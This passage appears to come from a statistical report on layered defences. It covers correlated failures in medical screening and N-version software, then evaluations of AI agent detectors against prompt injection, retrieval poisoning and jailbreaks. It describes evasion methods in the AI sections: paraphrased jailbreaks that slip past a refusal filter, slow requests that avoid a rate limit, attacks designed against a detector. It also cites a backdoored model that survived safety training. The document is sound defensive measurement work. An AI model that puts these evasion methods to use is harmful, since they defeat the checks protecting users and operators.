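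The comparison is inexact. The reanalysis assigned some cancers to a later round, which seems to be why it counts 36 instead of 40, but that can't explain a gap of 11 catches. Also, a false alarm rated "probably benign" usually leads to another scan after a few months, while one with a higher rating can lead to a biopsy, so the same FPR doesn't guarantee the same burden on patients.

### Running the tests in sequence

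Two medical tests can run in sequence, like the auditor and the judge, so that the first result decides who gets the second test. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out how this changes the ROC curve. A *rule-out* sequence gives the second test only to people the first test flags (the both-layers rule), and a *rule-in* sequence gives it only to people the first test clears (the either-layer rule).

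Mastrianni and colleagues keep the first test's threshold fixed and vary the second's. A rule-out sequence can only remove alarms, so its curve ends at the first test's FPR. The curve for a rule-in sequence begins at that FPR, because the second test can only add alarms. If the first test already has an FPR of 5%, an operator who needs 1% can't get it from a rule-in sequence, however strict the second test is.

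They tried this on mammograms from Emory University, 119 with cancer and 271 without, using a publicly available AI model as the first test and the original radiologists' decisions as the second. The table below gives the rates at one threshold for the AI model. Its last row is calculated from the other three.

| Emory mammograms | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 72.3% | 30.0% |
| Radiologists alone | 76.3% | 23.2% |
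| Rule-out sequence | 62.2% | 6.6% |
| Rule-in sequence | 86.4% | 46.6% |

If the errors had been independent, the rule-out sequence would have had a TPR of 55.2% and an FPR of 7.0%. The actual TPR is 7 points higher because the AI model and the radiologists tended to recognize the same cancers. Their assessments had a correlation of 0.40 on images with cancer but only 0.09 on the others. This combination favors a rule-out sequence. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that the area under such a sequence's curve, across the FPRs it can reach, grows with correlation among the ill and shrinks with correlation among the healthy. For a rule-in sequence, both effects reverse. This extends the covariance argument for the Down syndrome markers from one pair of thresholds to the whole curve.

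The rule-out sequence lowers sensitivity by 14 points, and the radiologists could also have reduced false alarms by being stricter. On the fitted curves, the sequence outperforms stricter radiologists at false-positive rates below about 15%. This finding is tentative because the data contain only one point for the radiologists, so Mastrianni and colleagues had to assume that the rest of the radiologists' curve has the same shape as the AI model's.

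A pair of tests should be compared with the better of its two members, even if the other one was installed first. In a Swedish dataset, the AI model was better than the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.85. When the AI model ruled out only the clearest cases, the sequence of the two beat the radiologists but generally fell short of the AI model alone. With a stricter AI threshold, the sequence did better than either alone at some false positive rates. In a Dutch dataset, every sequence did better than the radiologist but worse than the AI model.

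All these sequences are reconstructed from verdicts that radiologists gave without the help of an AI model. If a model removed the easy negatives, the remaining images would contain a higher share of cancers, and Mastrianni and colleagues expect radiologists to change their thresholds in response. A trial can measure the result directly. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the false positive rates matched without adjustment. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

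As in the Japanese trial, most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening. Based on the published rates, screening detected about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. The number diagnosed between screens fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.55, a difference that chance could explain.

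## Twenty-seven programs written separately that failed together

The two bone measurements missed mostly the same cases of Down syndrome, while the symptom score and the rapid test missed throat infections almost independently. These two examples don't establish that layers built separately, or on different principles, will miss different cases. Software engineers once relied on that assumption in *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The programs then run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that language models have revived experiments with it by making code easy to produce. Supporters of the method expected the versions to contain different mistakes, so that two would rarely fail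 on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students in graduate and senior-level classes wrote 27 versions of one program, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, reads up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them.

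Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. They compared each version's 241 outputs per input with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million cases in an earlier project. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. By this standard the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The versions averaged about 702 failures each.

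However, the failures clustered. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight versions failed at once on two of those. Knight and Leveson used the 27 separate failure rates to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same input if failures were independent. They subtracted the probability that no version fails and the probability that exactly one does from 1, which gives about 127 inputs in a million. The standard deviation of that count is about 11, so the observed count was roughly 100 standard deviations too high.

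The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. In each of these three pairs, one version came from each university.

| Pair of versions | Failures of each, in a million inputs | Both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 3 and 26 | 2,297 and 883 | 115 | 2.0 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11.1 |

Version 20 was right on 99.9% of all inputs, but it failed on every input that version 8 got wrong. As a second layer behind version 8, it would have had a conditional catch rate of 0 out of 323. The failures of versions 6 and 22 were close to independent, although their programmers had worked under the same rules.

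Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, both versions failed on about 13 inputs in a million. A single version failed on 702, so a second version was usually well worth having. But the joint failure rate was still about 36 times what you would get by multiplying the two versions' failure rates.

### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. One of the shared faults was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

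Another shared mistake caused almost no joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when numbers are rounded. According to Knight and Leveson, this fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

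Conversely, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about five years after Knight and Leveson's first results, reports that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. Comparing two designs for common weaknesses can therefore overstate or understate their overlap.

### What the critics said

The reply answers criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They attributed the result to a casual process and inexperienced programmers, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded that their programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they concede that the UCLA test cases may have been unusually difficult.

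The critics also cited a later UCLA study of six versions, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that the study counted faults but published no failure rates, so it couldn't show how often the versions failed together. They also answered the complaint that their six-page specification left little room for diversity, saying that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms and left even less.

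Another objection was that an N-version system gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions agree on the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. The objection doesn't apply to two detection layers, because a layer that misses an attack lets it pass, so two layers that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer.

The best evidence against the critics is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly. The group tested 20 versions developed by a method close to the one in UCLA's later study, and it also found that failures were not independent. Neither side had tested whether a stricter process would reduce the overlap in failures. Knight and Leveson claimed little more than that independence had failed for one program, and didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless.

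### Difficulty that varies from input to input

The students at the two universities could hardly have copied from each other, so something else must have linked their failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already proposed an explanation. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task. The *difficulty* of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, they fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

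joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The squared average is the independence benchmark. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that actually occurs is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is a sign that the input was probably a hard one, which makes a failure of the other program more likely. In the experiment with 27 versions, the benchmark accounts for about 0.4 of the 13 joint failures per million in an average pair. On this model, variation in difficulty accounts for the rest.

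The variance can greatly increase the number of versions needed. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical case in which programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average and a few inputs are much harder than the rest. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because difficulty varies, reaching that rate takes 17 versions.

The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), allowed for two different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

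joint failure rate = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for programs built by one method tend to be hard for programs built by the other. If those inputs tend to be easy for the other method's programs, the covariance is negative, and a pair with one program from each method fails together less often than independence predicts.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to two procedures for finding faults in one program, which is much closer to a pair of detection layers. Here, a fault's difficulty is the probability that a procedure misses it. Running the same procedure twice at best matches the benchmark, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. By the same reasoning, running one LLM judge twice on each action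 is a poor way to get a second layer.

### Easy attacks and hard ones

Suppose half of all attacks are easy and half are hard. Two layers each miss 2% of the easy attacks and 38% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each kind. Each layer misses 20% overall, so the independence benchmark is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. But both layers miss 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of the easy attacks and 0.38 × 0.38, or 14.44%, of the hard ones, which averages to 7.24% of all attacks.

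The covariance formula gives the same answer. Each layer's miss rate is 18 percentage points below its average on easy attacks and 18 points above it on hard ones, so the covariance is 0.18², or 3.24%. Adding this to the 4% benchmark gives 7.24%. The second layer catches 80% of all attacks but only 63.8% of those that the first layer missed, because 95% of the first layer's misses are hard attacks.

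Now suppose the attacks that are hard for one layer are easy for the other. Each layer still misses 20% of attacks, but the covariance is −3.24%, and only 0.76% of attacks get past both.

The mix of attacks matters as well. If both layers find the same attacks hard, a change in the mix gives these results:

| Share of attacks that are hard | Each layer misses | Independence predicts | Both miss | Conditional catch rate |
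|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.31% | 1.48% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 4.00% | 7.24% | 63.8% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 11.83% | 13.00% | 62.2% |
| 100% | 38.0% | 14.44% | 14.44% | 62.0% |

In the last row, the layers' misses are independent, yet more attacks get through than in any other row. An attacker who discovers which attacks are hard to catch can move the mix toward that row by sending more of them. This doesn't work if the layers have opposite weaknesses, because 0.76% of attacks get past both layers whatever the mix. The attacker would have to find a kind of attack that is hard for both layers to catch.

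A tester who sorts attacks into kinds can measure part of this. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) split the covariance between two particular programs into two parts. One comes from differences between kinds of input, as in the example above. The other is the average covariance within each kind, which the example sets to zero. In practice it is unlikely to be zero, because some hard attacks are harder than others.

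Littlewood and colleagues also warn against inferring independence from the design. Engineers often give a safety system two channels that measure different physical quantities. This makes both sensors less likely to break at once, but the programmers of the two channels may still find the same situations difficult. A claim that failures have low correlation therefore needs its own evidence, including when a text filter is paired with a check on an agent's actions.

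### Do alignment techniques fail together?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai apply this concern to methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. They compare seven techniques against seven general *failure modes*, conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The techniques include training a model on human ratings of its answers, having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and changing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The failure modes include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' refusal to accept the loss of performance that a safe system may require.

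Dung and Mai argue that no known technique is reliable enough alone, so safety has to come from combining several. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation. They infer that developers should proceed more cautiously if the failures are highly correlated, and that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over one that fails less often.

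That preference isn't always right. Of the three second layers compared behind the gate in Nous, the invented broad layer had the least favorable phi but left the fewest attacks undetected. The choice depends on how often each technique works where the existing one fails, which the paper doesn't measure.

Dung and Mai call their work an "exploratory theoretical analysis". Their probabilities are illustrations, and they conclude that techniques share failure modes by reasoning about how each one works. Sharing a failure mode means only that both techniques might fail under some condition. The four programs with the cosine mistake shared a failure mode in this sense, but they rarely failed together.

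The paper cites one experiment that bears directly on joint failure. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. Training on human ratings, training on examples of good answers, and adversarial training together failed to remove it. This shows that several techniques can fail on the same problem, but not how often they do.

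## What a layer adds to defences already in place

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a deployed system usually has a first layer before anyone adds a detector. The model stops many attacks by itself, and a new detector prevents harm only by catching attacks the model would have obeyed.

### Behind a model that already refuses

In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested a detector that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. The detector raises an alarm if the agent calls a fake tool that no legitimate task needs, sends out a fake password or key, or uses a value missing from an approved list, such as an unknown bank account. They ran 128 attacks on each model in each of AgentDojo's four work settings, for a total of 512 runs per model.

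AgentShield flagged between 25.8% and 36.5% of all attacks, depending on the model. On GPT-4o-mini it flagged 35.6%, or about 182. Rassul and Rashid count 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed, and AgentShield flagged 117 of them. If the model's refusals are the first layer, AgentShield's true positive rate is 35.6%, and its conditional catch rate, the share it flagged of the attacks the first layer missed, is 90.7%.

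| Question (GPT-4o-mini) | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does an attack set off the alarm? | about 182 of 512 | 35.6% |
| What share of the attacks the model obeys does AgentShield catch? | 117 of 129 | 90.7% |
| How many catches does it add, per attack attempted? | 117 of 512 | 22.9% |
| How many attacks get past both? | 12 of 512 | 2.3% |

The 35.6% is a poor measure of the detector's quality, because it would fall if the model refused more attacks. The 90.7% (Wilson interval 84.4% to 94.6%) is a better measure, but it doesn't show how many attacks are left to catch. Without AgentShield, attacks on Llama 3.3 succeeded in only 1.8% of runs, or about 9 of 512. A second layer could therefore have stopped at most about 9 successful attacks there, although AgentShield flagged about 132 runs.

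The count of obeyed attacks is doubtful, however. Elsewhere in the same study, attacks with no added defences succeeded in 10.0% of 512 runs (about 51) on GPT-4o-mini and in none on GPT-5-mini. Yet Rassul and Rashid also report catching all 125 attacks that GPT-5-mini obeyed, and they don't reconcile these figures. "Obeyed" may include runs in which the agent only began to follow the attacker, for example by calling a fake tool. If so, AgentShield would catch some of the obeyed attacks by definition, and many of its catches would not have prevented any harm.

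The denominator matters again in Rassul and Rashid's test of adaptive attacks. They wrote 48 attacks to evade AgentShield, some of them designed with full knowledge of its traps. They report no evasions on the two commercial models alongside a total of 1,728 runs, but that total covers all four models. Only 43 attacks succeeded on the commercial models, all on GPT-4o-mini. AgentShield caught all 43, which is compatible with an evasion rate of up to 8.2%. On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. Some escaped because Llama put spaces in bank account numbers, which prevented an exact match with the approved list.

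AgentShield raised no alarms in 485 harmless runs on GPT-4o-mini, which gives an upper limit of 0.8% on its false positive rate. The runs consist of 97 tasks, each repeated five times. If each task either always sets off an alarm or never does, the repeats add no information and the limit is 3.8%.

### Switching layers on and off

Recording both layers' verdicts on every case shows how the pair will perform only if neither layer changes the other's input. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tests three layers that don't meet this condition. They protect a system that answers questions about UK building rules by retrieving passages from a document collection and giving them to a language model. An attacker who can add documents can plant a false rule, for example about the width of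 an escape stair.

The retrieval layer ranks passages by several criteria, including whether they come from an approved document, and it kept all the planted passages from reaching the model. The graph layer checks a network of facts that the system extracts from its documents, and deletes links whose numbers contradict a table of verified values. The generation layer checks each sentence of the finished answer against the text it cites. If it can't confirm a sentence, it replaces the answer with advice to consult the original document.

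When the retrieval layer removes a planted passage, the model may write a different answer for the generation layer to check. The generation layer's verdicts on the old answers don't show how it will judge the new ones, so the only way to find out is to run the system with both layers on. A *full factorial* test runs every combination of layers on and off, so three layers require eight configurations (2 × 2 × 2).

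The attacker planted passages for 72 of the 150 questions, and the system answered each question three times in every configuration. The main measure is the share of correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong. This differs from a catch rate because a system can remove the planted text and still answer incorrectly.

| Layers on | Poisoned questions: correct | Poisoned questions: refused | Attack succeeded | Clean questions: correct |
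|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 0% | 15.7% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval | 85.6% | 0% | 2.3% | 92.3% |
| Graph | 44.9% | 0% | 16.7% | 87.2% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval and graph | 84.3% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 91.0% |
| Retrieval and generation | 19.4% | 76.9% | 0% | 32.1% |
| Graph and generation | 6.9% | 68.5% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| All three | 16.7% | 79.6% | 0% | 23.1% |

Alone, the retrieval layer raises the share of correct answers by 0.435, from 42.1% to 85.6%. With the generation layer on, it raises the share by only 0.148, from 4.6% to 19.4%. The difference between the two gains is the *interaction*:

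interaction = (gain with the generation layer on) − (gain with it off) = 0.148 − 0.435 = −0.287

If the layers' effects were additive, the interaction would be zero. Two reruns after corrections to the software gave similar values, −0.296 and −0.282, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference from zero.

Testing one layer at a time would not have shown how much the retrieval layer's gain depends on the other layers. Adding it to an undefended system gives a gain of 43.5 percentage points, while removing it from the full system, which leaves the graph and generation layers, gives a loss of only 9.7 points. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to the configuration it came from. The average gain across all four combinations of the other two layers is 26.9 points, which does not match the gain in any of them.

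The interaction also depends on whether the retrieval layer's effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. As a ratio, the layer doubles the share of correct answers when it works alone and quadruples it when the generation layer is on. The difference is the better measure for an operator who cares about the number of correct answers.

The gain is smaller mainly because the generation layer refuses about three-quarters of questions, whether or not the retrieval layer has removed the planted text. In the main run, it refused because it couldn't confirm answers from their sources, never because it found a contradiction. According to He, the system cites whole files, so the layer had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. A generation layer that received the exact passages might refuse less and interact differently with the retrieval layer.

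The attack success rate does not show how often a system refuses to answer. The thesis set a target of halving attack success, to 7.9% or less, and six of the seven defended configurations met it. Four of those six include the generation layer and answer fewer poisoned questions correctly than the undefended system. With all three layers on, attack success is zero, but the system answers only one poisoned question in six correctly.

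The retrieval layer seems to do no harm on clean questions, partly because every genuine document was on the approved list. To test a harder case, He added a real amendment to the building rules without approving it and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list. The retrieval layer had removed the amendment's passages, but their wording still reached the model through the descriptions in the fact network. The three layers work at different stages but share this weakness, because none of them checks those descriptions. Planted text also got through this way in two poisoned cases where He examined everything the model received. The false claim was in the descriptions and not in the retrieved passages.

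The graph layer had no clear effect in the test. It changed the share of correct answers by at most 2.8 percentage points in either direction, less than the 8.3-point spread across the undefended system's three runs (38.9% to 47.2%).

### A rate limit that hid other weaknesses

Each additional layer doubles the number of configurations in a full factorial test, so testers often run only some of them. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) compares four simulated chat servers. The first had no defences. The second had a refusal filter with eight text patterns. The third had budget limits, which capped the length of replies, allowed only one model and accepted at most five requests per second. The fourth had both the filter and the budget limits, and it also required a login for its list of tools and removed credentials from text. An automated scanner sent 17 kinds of attack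 and counted signs of weakness.

| Weaknesses found | No defenses | Refusal filter | Budget limits | Full server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaked system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncontrolled resource use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The full server included credential removal to prevent leaks of sensitive information, but the budget limits alone reduced the number of leaks to zero. The scanner sent its requests from one address, some in bursts. Once it exceeded five requests per second, the rate limit rejected further requests whatever they contained, including jailbreaks. An attacker who sent requests more slowly would have avoided the limit. An operator who trusted these counts might decide that credential removal was unnecessary, then allow leaks again by raising the limit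 for heavy users.

A second test showed that the budget limits do little against slow attacks. Maiorano took 60 attack prompts, had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase each one five times, and sent the originals and paraphrases slowly enough to stay under the rate limit. The refusal filter blocked 4 of the 20 original jailbreaks but only 5 of their 100 paraphrases. For prompts that try to extract the system prompt, it blocked 2 of the 8 originals and none of the 40 paraphrases. The budget limits blocked no originals or paraphrases of any kind. Maiorano describes budget limits as resistant to paraphrasing, which is true in that a limit on pace does not depend on wording, but paraphrasing could not have lowered their block rate in this test because it was already zero.

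The refusal filter's drop was also partly due to the test's design, because Gemini was instructed to avoid the original trigger words, which the filter looks for. Its 20% catch rate on the original jailbreaks is more informative. The same filter had eliminated every jailbreak finding in the scanner's test, but that test used only six jailbreak prompts.

Maiorano also put Gemini behind the full server's defences and found the same catch rates as for the filter alone. The test counted a prompt as blocked only if the server returned an error code or one fixed refusal phrase, so it would have missed a refusal that Gemini worded differently. The matching rates therefore don't show that the model's own refusals add nothing.

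The four servers don't form a factorial test. None combines only the refusal filter and the budget limits, so it's impossible to tell from the counts whether those two interact. The login requirement probably explains why open access to tools disappeared on the full server, but the counts alone don't prove it. Testing every combination of the full server's six controls would take 64 configurations. Maiorano suggests a *fractional factorial*, which runs a chosen subset, but some interactions then become indistinguishable from the effects of single controls. The study also sent no harmless requests, so it didn't measure how many ordinary users the rate limit would block.

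### A monitor behind a jailbreak guardrail

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) added a monitor to a guardrail that judges prompts one at a time. The monitor checks a stream of prompts for signs of a new attack *source*, meaning an attack method applied to a particular model. One version, Persist-3, compares the model's internal representation of each prompt with those from known sources and averages the evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if even the best-matching source fits poorly three times in a row. From then on, the system sends every prompt in the stream to a stricter review.

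The experiments replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat in streams of 80 prompts. In the "known-to-unknown" (KU) streams, the first 40 prompts come from a known source and the next 40 from one that the monitor had no data on. The KU streams contain 29,200 prompts, of which 1,729 had originally succeeded. The guardrail was either MTK, a recent jailbreak detector, or Meta's Prompt Guard 2. SR-DKW is a second version of the monitor that accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

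| System | Successful attacks blocked, of 1,729 | Added by the monitor | Extra interventions | Added blocks per 100 extra interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 682 | | | |
| MTK and Persist-3 | 845 | 163 | 2,240 | 7.28 |
| MTK and SR-DKW | 915 | 233 | 3,043 | 7.66 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 501 | | | |
| Prompt Guard 2 and Persist-3 | 682 | 181 | 3,403 | 5.32 |
| Prompt Guard 2 and SR-DKW | 764 | 263 | 4,513 | 5.83 |

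MTK missed 1,047 successful attacks, and Persist-3 blocked 163 of them, a conditional catch rate of 15.6%. Persist-3 made 2,240 extra interventions, and the other 2,077 stopped attack prompts that would have failed anyway. Every prompt in a KU stream is an attack, so none of these interventions were false alarms on ordinary users. In the streams that switch between two known sources, which also contain only attacks, Persist-3 raised the share of prompts with an intervention from 62.2% to 63.4%.

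Without harmless prompts, the test can't show how often the monitor would disrupt normal use. That rate could be high, because the monitor looks for prompts that resemble no known attack method, and most ordinary prompts presumably fit that description.

The added blocks also don't prove that the monitor is good at picking out attacks, because even a layer that intervened at random would show a gain under the either-layer rule. If MTK intervened on 62.2% of the KU prompts, as it did on the other streams, about 11,000 prompts would have got past it, including the 1,047 successful attacks. Intervening on those prompts at random would have blocked about 9.5 attacks per 100 interventions, more than either version of the monitor achieved. This estimate depends on the assumed 62.2%.

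Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would compare the monitor with other triggers that raise equally many alarms. They tried one alternative, a running average of the guardrail's own risk scores, which blocked no additional attacks. But they had set it to raise alarms much less often than Persist-3, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would outperform a trigger that raises as many alarms.

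The replay also assumes that stricter review stops every attack it receives, and that attackers don't react when it begins.

### Ten attack sources, not 1,729 separate attacks

Dividing 163 by 1,729 gives a gain of 9.4 percentage points for Persist-3 behind MTK, but Qian and colleagues report 7.4 points as their main result. They ran 50 *configurations*, each of which held out one of ten sources as the unknown one and used one of five random seeds. The 7.4 points is the average of the gains in the 50 configurations, weighted equally, whereas the 9.4 is a *pooled* gain that weights every successful attack equally.

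The pooled gain differs from the average gain because the number of successful attacks per configuration ranged from 18 to 77, and the monitor tended to block a larger share of them in configurations that had more. For example, if the monitor blocked none of 20 successful attacks in one configuration and 12 of 80 (15%) in another, the pooled gain would be 12 of 100, or 12 percentage points, but the average of the two configurations' gains would be 7.5 points.

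The pooled figure suits an operator who expects the same mix of successful attacks as in the test. The average across methods is more suitable for predicting the gain against a new attack method, because methods with many successes don't dominate it.

The uncertainty also depends on whether the attacks are independent. A Wilson interval for 163 of 1,729 runs from 8.1% to 10.9%, but it is calculated as if they were. Prompts from one source share a method, so a monitor that flags one as new will probably flag many others. The same prompt can also appear in several streams, so 1,729 is the number of occurrences, not of distinct prompts.

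Qian and colleagues therefore used a *clustered bootstrap*. They drew ten sources at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Each time they drew a source, they included all its configurations. They calculated the average gain for the ten draws, repeated this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval around the 7.4 points runs from 3.3 to 11.8, about three times as wide as the Wilson interval. It shows how much the result depends on which attack methods were in the test. With only ten sources to draw from, even this interval is approximate and may be too narrow.

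A standard approximation shows how similarity within sources reduces the information in a sample. If n attacks come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, then

effective number of unrelated attacks = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here m is about 173. The clustered bootstrap interval is about as wide as one from roughly 150 unrelated attacks would be, and a ρ of only 0.06 is enough to reduce the effective number of attacks from 1,729 to about 150. With ten sources and the same ρ, the effective number could not exceed about 167, however many prompts the testers took from each. A more precise estimate would require more attack methods.

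## Live traffic in which only the alarms are checked

Zhang and Jiang also tried Nous on live traffic, where nobody knew in advance which actions were harmful. For more than 11 days it ran in *shadow mode* beside an existing rule-based system, recording verdicts on the agents' calls without blocking any. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 161 calls that the old system passed, of which Zhang and Jiang count 157 as harmful and 4 as harmless. These calls account for all the disagreement, so the old system apparently flagged nothing that Nous passed.

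The labels are weak evidence. Zhang, who developed Nous, reviewed only a sample of the 157 and knew Nous's verdict on each call, and the paper warns of confirmation bias. In most of the 157, an agent read data and then sent it to a recipient outside the owner's trust boundary. The 4 false alarms followed the same pattern but had a legitimate internal recipient, so the labels depend on a judgment about recipients that another reviewer might make differently. The paper doesn't give the sample size. If Zhang reviewed 30 calls and all were harmful, up to 11.4% of the 157, or about 18, could still be false alarms.

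Zhang and Jiang do not describe reviewing the calls on which the two systems agreed, so a harmful call that both passed counts as agreement. They observed no regressions after Nous replaced the old system as the main interceptor. However, they would have noticed a harmful call that both systems had missed only if it caused visible damage or someone looked for it.

### Agreement when alarms are rare

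Two layers that seldom flag anything agree on nearly every call, even if they never flag the same one. If one layer flags 0.5% of calls and the other flags a different 0.5%, they agree on 99%. An old system that never flagged anything would have agreed with Nous on 99.47% of calls if Nous had flagged only those 161. Zhang and Jiang don't report how many calls both systems flagged, which is the figure that matters.

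*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 when two systems agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. With the same raw agreement of 99.47%, kappa is 0.11 if both systems flagged the same 10 calls in addition to the 161, and 0.92 if they flagged the same 1,000.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports a case where the overlap can be worked out. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B answered 313 harmful prompts 25 times each, and two automatic graders scored the 7,825 replies.

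| Instructions to the model | Flags by each grader | Agreement | Kappa | Flagged by both, of those flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety prompt | 46 and 102 | 98.85% | 0.387 | 29 of 119 |
| No safety prompt | 485 and 466 | 95.82% | 0.634 | 312 of 639 |

With the safety prompt, chance alone would produce 98.1% agreement. The graders agreed less often without it, yet their flags overlapped twice as much.

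A period in shadow mode can still help to improve a layer. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for Uber's customer-facing agents that watches live traffic in this mode. When Uber finds legitimate requests that the guardrail's list of permitted requests doesn't cover, it adds them. But to calculate a TPR or an FPR from a count of disagreements, you have to know which calls were harmful, including any that both systems passed.

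### What checked alarms can establish

Suppose an operator checks every alarm from either layer. That gives three of the four counts for the harmful set: a cases that both layers flagged, b that only the first flagged, and c that only the second flagged. The number that neither flagged, d, remains unknown. The first layer's TPR is (a + b)/(a + b + c + d) and the second's is (a + c)/(a + b + c + d), so the operator can calculate neither. But the denominators are the same, and they cancel in the ratio:

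second layer's TPR / first layer's TPR = (a + c)/(a + b)

The false alarms give the ratio of the FPRs in the same way. McNemar's test also still works, because it uses only the cases where the layers disagree.

Medical researchers need this method because doctors can't biopsy everyone who tests negative on two screening tests. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, note that without those biopsies, researchers can't get an unbiased estimate of either test's own TPR or FPR. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* adapts the sample size formulas to studies in which only people with at least one positive result get the definitive test.

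Checked alarms provide much of the information needed to decide whether to add a layer. They give the number of added catches and the number of false alarms per added catch. If the review was right, Nous raised one false alarm for every 39 added catches. When harm is rare, checked alarms also closely estimate the FPR, because almost all the unflagged traffic is harmless. Nous's 4 extra false alarms in about 30,000 calls come to roughly 0.013%. However, calculating the ratio of the TPRs requires the number of harmful calls that both systems flagged. If that number was 50, Nous's TPR was 4.1 times the old system's, and if it was 1,000, only 1.16 times.

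### Two detectors on a travel website

Web scraping means using bots to copy a site's content, such as a competitor's prices. The travel technology company Amadeus watches for it with two tools. CommTool, a pseudonym for a commercial product, sits in front of the website, tests each visitor's browser and blocks suspected bots. Arcane, which Amadeus built, reads the server's logs afterward and looks for unusual sessions.

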